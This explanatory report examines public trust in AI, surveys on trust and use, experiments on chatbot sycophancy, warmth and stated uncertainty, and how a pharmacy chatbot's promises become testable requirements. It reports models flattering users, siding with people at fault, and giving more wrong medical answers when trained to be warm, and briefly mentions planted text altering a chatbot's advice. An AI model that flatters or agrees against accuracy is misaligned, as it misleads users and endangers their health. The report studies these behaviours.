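The philosopher Giacomo Zanotti helped write the 2023 defence of the term "trustworthy AI", but he argues in the 2025 paper *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted* that developers and regulators shouldn't make people's actual trust their goal.

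One of his reasons is that trust depends on contextual and non-rational factors that may have little to do with whether a system deserves it. For example, according to Lee and See's review, dominant people tend to like a computer that uses phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive people prefer "Perhaps you should do this", even though the phrasing doesn't make the advice any better.

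The natural reply is to give people better cues, which should help. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) treats such cues as deliberate choices that designers are accountable for, and distinguishes a model's trustworthiness from how a product communicates it. But it also warns that even technically sound explanations can make people rely on a system too much, so designers can't assume that a true cue is harmless.

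Zanotti also objects that some widely used ways of fostering trust are ethically questionable. The pharmacy could, for instance, give its chatbot a white coat and a kindly face. Defenders can rightly reply that, in principle, this is an objection only to the methods, since refunds and published test results also win trust and deceive nobody. But in practice the goal can favour the worse method. Suppose the white coat costs £500 and raises the trust score by five points, while halving the error rate costs £500,000 and raises the score by two, because few customers notice the errors. A manager whose bonus depends on the score then has a reason to choose the white coat.

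Zanotti's most serious argument is that trust can lead people to stop monitoring systems whose risks are considerable and often unknown. In the model, suppose a customer can check each answer against the official leaflet, which takes effort worth 3 and catches every mistake, so that a wrong answer does no harm beyond the effort. At 97% reliability, checking lowers the average value of an answer only from 7 to 6.7. If an overnight update that the customer can't foresee then cuts reliability to 80%, a customer who checks still gains an average of 5 per use, while one who has stopped checking loses 10.

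The best reply is that consumers needn't do the monitoring themselves. People step into lifts without inspecting the cables because inspectors do it for them, and institutions can likewise check AI systems on consumers' behalf. But Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, reports evidence that human overseers of AI are unreliable too, since they may lack competence or have harmful incentives. Somebody therefore has to check the overseers. Where such checks work, Zanotti's argument is much weaker, but it keeps most of its force for new systems that nobody yet knows how to inspect.

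### Who benefits when people trust?

*The problem with trust* (Krüger and Wilson, 2022) reviews more than 100 articles, government strategies and other texts on AI and society, and concludes that they increasingly treat the public's trust as a commodity. Companies and governments need people to use AI services and supply data, so they look for ways to obtain trust and focus less on whether the systems deserve it.

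Krüger and Wilson quote a Nordic Council of Ministers report that calls trust "a type of gold" for the region. They also quote Belgium's AI strategy, which warns that when public trust is lacking, "innovation is off the table", and a World Economic Forum report, which says that whether people are comfortable with AI "may already be moot" and then recommends building trust in it. Krüger and Wilson object that such language treats the interests of users as the same as those of vendors and investors, when the two may be directly opposed. They also reject talk of a "partnership" between people and AI, because the system keeps learning about its users while users know very little about the system.

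They chose their texts selectively and say the sample isn't strictly representative. It shows that influential bodies write this way, but it is weak evidence that the habit is growing.

Defenders of the goal can also point out that wanting trust for a further purpose is not sinister. A blood bank wants donors' trust so that they will give blood, and few donors mind. Krüger and Wilson welcome strong data protection, though they worry when Germany's strategy presents the resulting trust as a competitive advantage. A useful test is whether the organisation would still protect people if it had an easier way to win their trust. The shopping assistant on commission fails this test because its provider profits most from customers who never compare prices. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) also acknowledges that some parties may benefit from unwarranted trust.

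Krüger and Wilson also criticize the idea of calibrated trust. They object that words such as "overtrust" and "undertrust" imply that one can weigh trust like the ingredients of a cake. This objection does not apply to the model above, because it compares the chatbot's reliability with what the customer does and does not measure attitudes. A government that tried to calibrate a whole population's trust would find the objection much harder to avoid.

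### When distrust is reasonable

Calibration also assumes that a right answer is good for the consumer. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, describe a health insurer that uses a system to estimate people's risk of various illnesses, then raises premiums or refuses cover. Even if independent agencies have certified that the system meets every requirement, a customer could still have good reason to distrust it. The insurer has a financial incentive to overestimate risks, even if it doesn't do so, and the customer can't see how the scoring works. One might also think a machine should never make such a decision.

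One could reply that the customer is confusing the accuracy of the scores with the fairness of their use. If audits show that the scores are accurate, the customer should believe them, but can still object that the insurer uses them unfairly. This reply works for the third reason, which is an objection to the practice and would remain even if the scores were perfect. It works less well for the incentive, because an audit covers the past, and a company that profits from overestimating may start doing so after the auditors have left. Distrust based on that incentive gives people a reason to demand repeated audits and a right of appeal.

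In the model, an accurate score might be worth 10 to the insurer and −50 to a customer with an expensive illness, so more accuracy makes that customer worse off. If a doctor used the same score to offer early screening, it could greatly benefit the same person, and refusing it out of suspicion of the insurer would be unwise. Paaßen and colleagues can accept this, because they define healthy distrust as a justified and careful stance towards particular uses of AI. They also note that a person can both trust and distrust one system, for example by trusting it on the tasks it was trained for and distrusting it on others.

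Everett and colleagues go further, writing that even if an AI system could teach and mark as well as human teachers, it wouldn't follow that schools should replace them with it. Similarly, a town might prefer to keep its pharmacist even if a chatbot's answers were just as good. Neither preference reflects miscalibrated trust, so a campaign to increase trust wouldn't address the reasons for it.

### Target, by-product or warning signal

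Most of these objections apply to trust as a target, meaning a number that a company or ministry tries to raise, and have much less force against trust as a by-product. Isaac, in *Navigating trust in transformative technologies*, expects trustworthiness to foster trust, which in turn shapes how societies adopt a technology. That is the right order, but trustworthiness can fail to foster trust. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) points out that users' trust doesn't automatically match a system's trustworthiness, partly because people may be reacting to those responsible for the system. A billing scandal at the pharmacy chain could drive customers away from a good chatbot. The chain would have to deal with the scandal, and publishing the chatbot's test results would help customers judge the advice separately.

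Trust can also serve as a warning signal, though a noisy one. In the Times Higher Education interview *Onora O'Neill*, the philosopher remarks that people who say they don't trust hospital consultants still want their operations and get cross about delays. Usage is no better a measure, since people also use systems they don't trust. Changes in trust and differences between groups are more informative than the overall level. Steady trust can also be a bad sign, for example if a system's error rate has doubled since the last update and customers haven't noticed.

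Suppose the pharmacy chain's surveys show that trust in the chatbot has fallen sharply among customers who write in Polish. A manager with a target for customer trust might commission a reassuring advertisement in Polish, while one who treats the fall as a warning would have a Polish-speaking pharmacist check a few hundred answers. If the doses are wrong, the customers were right to distrust the chatbot, and the chain should withdraw the Polish service until it has fixed the errors. If the answers are as good as the English ones, the chain can publish the results in Polish and let customers decide whether to trust the service.

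## What makes consumers trust AI, and does their trust track quality?

A manager who wants to treat a fall in customers' trust as a warning needs to know what affects that trust. Surveys have found that many people use AI they don't fully trust, so trust predicts behaviour less well than most guidelines assume. Experiments have found that people trust a chatbot more when it agrees with them or writes at length, and neither is much evidence that its answers are right. But people do respond sensibly when a chatbot says it isn't sure.

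### Using AI without trusting it

In the AI Monitor 2026, a survey of 23,532 adults in 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, 63% agreed that they don't always trust AI tools but use them anyway, and 31% agreed that they trust the tools and so don't check their work.

Each statement combines two claims, so the answers are hard to interpret. Someone might reject "I trust them and so don't check" because they check everything, or because they never check but don't feel much trust either. "Don't always trust" also expresses only mild distrust. A driver who ignores a satnav when it directs them into a river doesn't always trust it, and is right not to. The 63% therefore includes careful people as well as uneasy ones.

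Ipsos' *People don’t trust AI tools, but use them anyway*, a survey of Americans, reports similar results. Two in three AI users said they used tools they didn't trust, and 29% said they didn't check the AI's work because they trusted it. Among people familiar with AI, 89% trusted it to be fast, but they trusted it least on privacy. Hardly any users can find out where their data goes, so their doubts about privacy probably come more from news stories and general suspicion than from anything they have observed.

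Between 2024 and 2025, a larger survey asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries about trust more directly (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, 2025). The University of Melbourne produced the study with KPMG, an accounting firm that helped fund it and advises companies on trustworthy AI, though the university team worked independently. The survey found that 66% of people regularly used AI on purpose and 72% accepted its use, but only 46% were willing to trust it. The other 54% includes people who were unsure. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025), a summary of the results, gives relying on a system's output and sharing information with it as examples of willingness to trust.

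In all 47 countries surveyed, people trusted AI's technical ability more than its safety and security. Consumers evidently don't treat these as one value, even if many guidelines do. This supports O'Neill's point that a general question about trust hides such distinctions.

The Melbourne report describes public trust as "central to sustained acceptance and adoption" of AI, much as the guidelines do. Its own figures rule out the strongest version of this claim, that people use AI regularly only if they are willing to trust it. In the report, 66% of people use AI regularly but only 46% are willing to trust it, so at least 20% use it regularly without being willing to trust it. That is about three in ten regular users, and the share is higher if some of those willing to trust AI don't use it regularly.

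A weaker claim, that trust makes people more likely to use AI, fits the figures better. In emerging economies, 57% of people trust AI and 80% use it regularly, compared with 39% and 58% in advanced economies. But people in emerging economies also report more training and more benefits from AI. Good results from a tool may lead people to trust it, and a survey that measures trust and use at once can't show which came first.

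Trust may also affect how people use AI more than whether they use it. Suppose two customers ask the pharmacy's chatbot about hay fever tablets, and only one then checks the leaflet. The customer who doesn't check takes a much greater risk, but the chain's usage statistics don't show the difference.

Distrust doesn't reliably lead people to check AI output, though. Employees in the Melbourne study trusted AI at work about as little as the public trusts AI in general, yet two in three said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. The share who had relied on unevaluated output is about twice the 31% of people who told Ipsos that they trust AI tools and so don't check. The surveys asked different people different questions, but one likely reason for the gap is that people often skip the check because they are busy.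 Someone with a report due soon may paste in a chatbot's summary without forming an opinion on whether to trust it.

People who trust AI do not always stop checking it. Those who knew more about AI tended both to trust it more and to engage with it more critically. This is mildly reassuring given Zanotti's worry that trust makes people stop monitoring, although people who consider themselves well informed may also exaggerate how careful they are.

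The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* found that half of the people who had seen AI answers in search results trusted them. Many said they verified the answers, especially on health and politics, where a mistake would do the most harm. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of the same survey, 33% said they always or often clicked on the links in such answers, 37% sometimes did, and 28% rarely or never did. These are self-reports, and few people like to admit that they trusted medical information without checking it.

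### Trusting a chatbot that agrees

Surveys can't show what causes trust, so researchers have also run experiments where they change one feature of a chatbot and measure the effect on people's ratings. They have most thoroughly studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common sycophancy is. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. The Decoder describes one person who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top-voted reply on Reddit was that people are supposed to take their rubbish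 home, whereas GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

The researchers then tested the effect on users in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel of this kind and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set either to take their side or to disapprove.

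On seven-point scales, people in the live chats rated the agreeable chatbot 0.43 points higher for competence and 0.45 points higher for integrity, and were 0.61 points more inclined to use it again. They also left the conversation about one point more convinced that they had been right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

The chatbot would have agreed with anyone, so its agreement was not evidence of quality. If two sisters quarrelled over who should host Christmas and each described the quarrel to such a chatbot, it would tell both that they were right, and neither would learn anything about who had behaved badly. In the real conflicts nobody could check who was at fault, so some of the flattered participants may well have been in the right. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and in one of the experiments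 those who saw it as more objective were also more swayed by its flattery.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they lacked a neutral condition, which the researchers left out because people tended to read neutral replies as approving. Participants saw either approval or disapproval, so the gap in trust might mean that flattery increases trust or that criticism reduces it.

Some of the same researchers later added a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one of five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 391 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those with the sycophantic one felt more validated, by 0.73 standard deviations, and better cared for, by 0.54, but they did not rate its information and practical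 advice noticeably higher. This is encouraging, since it means people could enjoy the flattery without mistaking it for knowledge. The disapproving chatbot in the earlier experiments may have upset people enough that they also rated it less competent.

In another of the five studies, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot in random order, without labels, and picked the one they most wanted to continue talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice. So people can knowingly prefer a chatbot because it is pleasant to talk to, and a company that treats that preference as a judgment of the quality of its advice will be wrong about many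 of its users.

The effects also lasted beyond one conversation. In the longest study, which had 1,364 participants, those with a chatbot talked to it every other day for three weeks. Participants with a sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful and were more willing to act on the advice than those with a neutral one. They felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, although the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people, with a rating of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

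Both groups of experiments deal with personal problems, where comfort is part of what people want. Naveed and Fain (2026) studied more ordinary tasks in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They instructed GPT-5.4-mini to act as an objective assistant, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one, and used its default behaviour as a baseline. They first tested the assistants on published benchmarks, including one in which a simulated user repeatedly argues for a wrong answer.

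| Assistant | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accuracy under pressure | Users' trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% | lower than for the baseline |
| Baseline | 71.7% | 59.6% | |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% | no significant difference from the baseline |

Then 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the assistants, and 198 others used one to improve two emails they had written. Users trusted the objective assistant less than the baseline, and found it less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. It had been instructed to stay respectful, so its tone probably isn't the whole explanation.

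Participants appear to have trusted the most accurate assistant least, but those who discussed the four-day week had little chance to notice its accuracy because the topic has no correct answer. In the email task, an AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the finished emails, so participants may have had no difference in quality to respond to. The study is better evidence that people dislike being contradicted than that they dislike accuracy. A fairer test would let users find out which answers were wrong and then ask them again how much they trust the assistant.

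The sycophantic assistants did no better than the baseline, perhaps because the default model already agreed with users most of the time and extra flattery added little. But each assistant had only about 50 users per study, so a modest difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

Companies therefore have an incentive to make chatbots that flatter users, because flattery brings more return visits and contradicting users may lose some of their trust. Companies can resist this incentive, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o for being too sycophantic. The pharmacy chain would face the same incentive on a smaller scale whenever a customer wrote "I'm pretty sure ibuprofen is fine with warfarin". The correct reply is that it isn't, and a one-star rating for that reply would not show a fault in the chatbot.

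### Warmer chatbots and their mistakes

Warmth can also make a model seem trustworthy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define warmth as the degree to which a model's answers lead users to infer good intentions. They told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer style while preserving their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten responses, and human raters confirmed that these models seemed warmer.

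Across tests of general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm models' share of wrong answers was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models', an increase of about 60%. The gap was 8.6 points on the medical questions, and it grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. In an example that the Oxford Internet Institute published with the study, someone asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reply that this is a hoax, but a warm one calls coughing "an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack".

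Training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style. These cold models made about as many mistakes as the originals, or fewer. The warm models matched the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on one test. A provider that relied on those tests would probably not notice the problem.

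The medicines chatbot in the earlier model of gains and losses is right 97% of the time and worth 7 per use to the customer. If warmth training raised its 3% error rate by 60%, it would be right 95.2% of the time and still be worth 5.2 per use. If the training instead added the full 7.4 percentage points to the error rate, the chatbot would be right 89.6% of the time, and the customer would do slightly better without it. The smaller increase seems more plausible for a system that starts out this accurate, but only a test of the particular chatbot could confirm that.

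In these five models, a warm manner was evidence of slightly worse answers. That may not be true of every warm chatbot, since the models, of which GPT-4o is the best known, are now old, and large companies may use more careful training methods. Merely instructing a model to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects.

The study also measured mistakes and didn't ask anyone how much they trusted the models. One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments helps fill this gap by varying a reply's tone separately from its content, and it suggests that tone alone does little to gain trust. A warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on how competent people thought the chatbot was, how good they found the reply, or whether they would come back. It had some effect on how much they trusted the chatbot's integrity, but this depended on whether the reply was also flattering.

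Warm chatbots may gain more trust because they agree with users more. When users stated a false belief along with their question, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. A provider that trained its chatbot to sound kinder might therefore see its trust scores rise and credit the friendly tone, when customers trusted the chatbot more because it corrected them less often.

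### What a label tells people

A certificate from a competent tester ought to be better evidence of quality than a pleasant manner. A label is stronger evidence when it is harder for bad apps to get. Suppose half of all medicines apps are good, and a tester gives its label to 95% of the good apps and 10% of the bad ones. An app with the label is then good about 90% of the time. If companies can award themselves a label without testing, an app that carries one is no more likely to be good than any other. A shopper who can't tell the two labels apart will trust the tester's label too little or the self-awarded one too much.

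Research on how consumers respond to AI labels is thin. *A consumer perspective of AI certification* (Blösser and Weihrauch, 2023) reports an online experiment on who people think should certify AI in four areas where it makes decisions. Participants approved most of certification by government, and preferred non-profit certifiers to for-profit ones. The experiment measured approval of the certifier, so it doesn't show whether a government label would make people trust a product more, or whether that trust would be justified.

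Consumers' preference is partly reasonable. A company that certifies itself has an obvious interest in the result, and Blösser and Weihrauch cite research which found that many companies with their own AI principles had taken few concrete steps to follow them. But a certifier also needs expertise. Some scholars argue that government bodies lack the expertise to assess AI and can't keep up as it changes, and shoppers can't judge a certifier's competence from a logo.

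An accurate label can also mislead consumers. The certification that Blösser and Weihrauch discuss covers fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability. A medicines chatbot could deserve such a certificate and still give poor answers about drug interactions. A customer who saw the certificate next to an answer about warfarin would very likely assume it covered the answer's accuracy.

Cheng and colleagues tested a simpler kind of label. In their experiment, 801 people read replies written by an AI system, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written the replies. On seven-point scales, these participants rated the adviser 0.56 points higher for competence and 1.09 points higher for integrity than the others did. The texts were identical, so the difference in trust could not reflect a difference in quality.

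Flattery made people feel more in the right and less willing to make amends. Labeling the advice as coming from a person or an AI made no significant difference to this effect, and participants who said they trusted the adviser less were influenced about as much as everyone else. Telling people that they are dealing with AI may therefore lower the trust they report without making them more careful. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses trust surveys to estimate how exposed people are to bad advice.

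### Long answers and honest doubts

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied whether people can tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, the question that matters most to the pharmacy's customers. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Most lacked the expertise to answer the questions themselves, so they had to judge by how the explanations sounded.

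The researchers scored these judgements by how often a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. Participants scored about 59% to 60% with the models' ordinary explanations, while the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers scored 75% to 78%. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

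Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This may exaggerate how overconfident people are in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 55% right. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right 90% of the time would look very overconfident in this experiment but might be about right in daily life. The experiment used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Today's models are far more accurate, so the same general confidence may now be better justified. However, greater accuracy does not make it easier to spot which answers are wrong, and may make it harder because people get less practice.

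In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long version had a median of 115 words and the short version 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence. Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. They scored 54% with the long version and 57% with the shortest.

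Length is sometimes a weak cue to accuracy. In the warmth study, each extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate about 0.3 percentage points lower. An answer would have to be 1,000 characters longer to suggest a drop of three points, and a provider can add that much to any answer at almost no cost.

Other kinds of help can also make people more confident in wrong judgements. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, either unaided or with help such as a model's explanations or retrieved documents. Unaided, they were mostly guessing, and their confidence was appropriately low. With help, their average confidence rose above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether they were right or wrong.

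In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, each explanation began with a phrase indicating that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Participants' confidence fell with each step down from "sure" to "not sure", for all three models. When the researchers looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants judged the models' accuracy better overall and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that ordinary people can make good use of a model's stated uncertainty when it is accurate.

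Better judgement did not lead to better answers in the experiment. When participants rejected the model's choice on a multiple-choice question and picked another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's choice was right 39% of the time. They had good reason to doubt the model but no other source to consult. A customer who can ring a pharmacist is in a much better position because they can check an answer they doubt.

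The wording helps users only if it reflects how confident the model really is. The researchers had assigned it without regard to the model's confidence, and participants believed "I am sure" even when the model had no good reason to be sure. A provider could therefore use the same phrase to help customers or to mislead them. To help them, it needs a chatbot that can identify where it is likely to be wrong, and the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested had improved little at this on general research tasks.

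Even a crude version would be useful for the medicines chatbot. It could say "I'm not sure about this one, please ask the pharmacist" whenever a question mentions two drugs, without having to identify which of its answers about drug interactions are wrong. Customers who followed this advice would rely on the chatbot only for simple questions, which was worthwhile in the earlier model even though relying on every answer was not. They would probably also report slightly less trust in the chatbot if surveyed.

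## How do the commitments become requirements in development?

A pharmacy chain that promises a reliable, safe and secure chatbot has to tell its developers what to build and what would count as failure. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, suggest treating these promises like other software qualities. Developers would write them as requirements at the start of design and check them later, with numbers where possible and otherwise by asking whether the team followed accepted practice. Zhu and colleagues also think an AI system cannot be specified completely, so any list of requirements will have gaps.

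### From a promise to a test plan

The work starts with a statement of intended use. The chain might write that its chatbot answers adults' questions, in English, about over-the-counter painkillers and hay fever tablets, including whether they are safe to take with common prescription drugs, and that it doesn't give doses for children. Parents will ask about children anyway, so the developers also have to list the misuse they can foresee and make the chatbot pass such questions to a pharmacist.

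They then list hazards and threats by working backwards from the harm. A customer on warfarin might bleed after taking ibuprofen because the chatbot said it was safe. The chatbot might have failed to recognise the brand name the customer used, or an attacker might have planted text on a page it read. Khlaaf's advice to treat attacks as one kind of hazard makes sense here, since both causes lead to the same harm.

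The chain next sets a threshold, because nobody can test "the chatbot must be safe". Suppose customers ask 400 questions a day, or 146,000 a year, and 2% of them (2,920) concern blood thinners. If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the blood-thinner questions, the chain can expect fewer than three such answers a year. If the chain applied the same threshold to all questions, it would permit up to 146 dangerous answers a year. All of them could be about blood thinners, in which case 1 in 20 blood-thinner questions would get a dangerous answer.

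Kuwajima and Ishikawa (2019), in *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, say that developers should divide a large learned function into small parts, with help from experts in the field, and evaluate each part. Their example is a pedestrian detector, which testers should check separately for different types of pedestrian and different weather.

Whether three dangerous answers a year are tolerable depends on how many customers would follow the advice, what they would do without the chatbot, and how much harm the chain is willing to cause. This is not a technical question, so somebody has to decide, and the plan should name them.

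| Promise | What could go wrong | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | The chatbot is good on average but poor on one type of drug | At least 97% of answers right for each type of drug | Pharmacists mark a random sample for each type |
| Safe | It tells a customer on warfarin to take ibuprofen | Fewer than 1 dangerous answer in 1,000 questions about blood thinners; every refusal offers a way to reach a pharmacist | About 3,000 new questions with no dangerous answer; a check of every refusal |
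| Secure | Planted text changes the advice, or an attacker steals records | It reads only official leaflets and has no access to prescription records | A check of its permissions; a week of attacks by hired experts |
| Customers trust it where they should | They rely on it for children's doses | It states what it covers and refers questions about children | Test users explain what they think it covers |

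The security requirements don't specify a failure rate, because an attacker can choose the question. A chatbot without access to the records can't leak them, no matter how clever the attack is.

The plan also has to name someone who may stop the release. The EU's code of practice for providers of the most capable general-purpose models can help with this choice. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough money, staff, information and computing power. At the pharmacy chain, the product manager might own the risk of bad advice, the chief pharmacist might help to manage and monitor it, an auditor might check their work, and the board might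 oversee everyone. The chief pharmacist would be a sensible person to hold the veto, because a product manager with a launch date to meet will be tempted to dismiss a bad result as chance.

Finally, the team keeps the test questions, the answers, the marks, the exact version of the chatbot and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. Without these records, nobody can tell whether an update has made the chatbot worse.

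### Three thousand questions without a dangerous answer

The figure of 3,000 comes from a short calculation. Suppose the chatbot gives a dangerous answer with probability p, independently each time. Its chance of getting through n questions without one is (1 − p)^n. The testers want a clean run to be unlikely, with a chance of at most 5%, for any chatbot that fails the requirement. At p = 1/1,000, this means

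0.999^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994

The general version is called the rule of three, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After n independent trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. By the same arithmetic, a customer would need 29 correct answers in a row before concluding that a chatbot is right more than 90% of the time.

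The test can also fail chatbots that meet the requirement. A chatbot with a true rate of one dangerous answer in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would pass a 3,000-question test only 22% of the time. At 1 in 10,000, it would pass 74% of the time. Testers can allow some dangerous answers if they set the number in advance and ask more questions. They need about 4,750 questions to allow one dangerous answer and about 6,300 to allow two.

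Providers do have to decide in advance. Suppose one tries 20 versions of a chatbot, each with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, and releases the first to pass. Each version has only a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

The trials must also be independent and resemble what customers ask. Asking 300 questions ten times each doesn't amount to 3,000 independent trials, because the best models in Kelly and colleagues' exam nearly always got a given question right every time or wrong every time. At eight blood-thinner questions a day, the chain would need 375 days to collect 3,000 real ones, and it can't collect any from a chatbot it hasn't released. The testers will have to write many of the questions themselves, so the result will depend on how well they guess the way customers write.

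Marking 3,000 answers then takes a pharmacist 100 hours, at two minutes each, and the work must be repeated for each new version. A second AI model could do the marking, but if it misses one dangerous answer in five, the test needs 3,750 questions to support the same claim.

For a requirement of 1 in 100,000, the testers would need 300,000 questions. Most providers could not manage that and would do better to change the design. For example, ordinary software could display the official warning whenever a question mentions a blood thinner, whatever the language model writes. Testers would still have to check that the software recognises misspelled drug names, but that is a much smaller job.

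### Official lists and company standards

Several official bodies and companies have published tools for turning principles into requirements. These tools are good at getting developers to ask the right questions, but mostly let them set the thresholds themselves.

The expert group that wrote the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines included a trial assessment list with them and published the final version in July 2020. The trial list divides each of the group's seven requirements into narrower topics and then into questions. Kuwajima and Ishikawa quote a question under "technical robustness and safety" about whether developers have considered which kinds of attack might work against the system. The question is useful, but a provider could truthfully answer yes after a single meeting, without fixing anything.

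Kuwajima and Ishikawa compared the list with SQuaRE, an international family of standards for measuring software quality. SQuaRE has formulas for some of the qualities on the list. For example, it measures one aspect of reliability by the mean time between failures, which is operating time divided by the number of failures. It didn't cover fairness or risks to people's autonomy, so they proposed adding them. They also found that many of its formulas count the functions that work, which makes little sense for a learned system that performs one big function with varying success.

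A list of questions can have more force if the answers have consequences. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes the questionnaire that Canadian federal bodies must complete before they automate a decision about people. The questionnaire has 51 questions about risk and 34 about measures to reduce it, and the answers place the project on one of four levels. The lowest level calls for basic documentation, and the highest calls for outside experts to review the system.

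NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the medicines chatbot, governing means deciding who is accountable for it. Mapping means describing its setting and everyone it affects, including the pharmacists who will get the questions it can't answer. Measuring means estimating how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, and managing means choosing controls and monitoring whether they work. NIST has added a profile for generative AI that covers risks such as confidently stated falsehoods, which it calls "confabulation". The functions correspond closely to the steps in the chatbot's test plan, but the chain would still have to set the figure of 1 in 1,000 itself.

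Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, which the company wrote for its own teams and published in its second version in June 2022, has three goals for reliability and safety:

- RS1: teams work out the conditions under which the system should perform reliably and safely, fix the problems they find and inform customers.
- RS2: they design the system so that they can quickly put right failures they know about or can predict.
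- RS3: they monitor the system, collect feedback and keep evaluating it.

RS1 is close to the engineers' definition of reliability, because it ties performance to stated conditions. The chatbot's conditions would include the type of drug, the customer's language and perhaps the length of the question. To meet RS2, the chain could have a switch that turns off only the answers about drug interactions. RS3 mostly applies after release. The Standard is more concrete than most ethics guidelines, but Microsoft both sets the acceptable error rates and judges whether its products meet them.

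For security, the main official text is *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the British and American cybersecurity agencies published with partners from other countries in November 2023. It covers design, development, deployment and operation. It advises developers to consider possible attacks before choosing a model, track where their data and software components come from, and release a system only after testing its security. It also advises them to treat a major update like a new version. This applies to safety too, because a provider can change a chatbot's behaviour without changing its name or appearance.

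### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, an EU regulation adopted in 2024, requires similar steps for systems it classes as high-risk, mostly in three of its articles.

In *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Schuett calls Article 9 the key provision on risk management. It requires providers to identify and evaluate risks throughout a system's life, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Providers must first try to remove or reduce each risk through design, then control what remains, and then inform and train users. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Providers must also test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they set in advance. The chain's limit of 1 dangerous answer in 1,000 would be such a threshold.

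Article 15 of the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act doesn't specify what level is appropriate. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*, a page on the European Commission's website, explains that providers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use and guard against attacks such as tampering with training data. The research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* turns the article into yes-or-no checks, one of which is whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits. A chatbot that gave wrong answers 20% of the time could pass that check if its provider had documented that error rate.

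Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, record-keeping and handling incidents, and a description of who is responsible for what. Under the amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), small providers may do this on a smaller scale, as long as their products offer the same level of protection.

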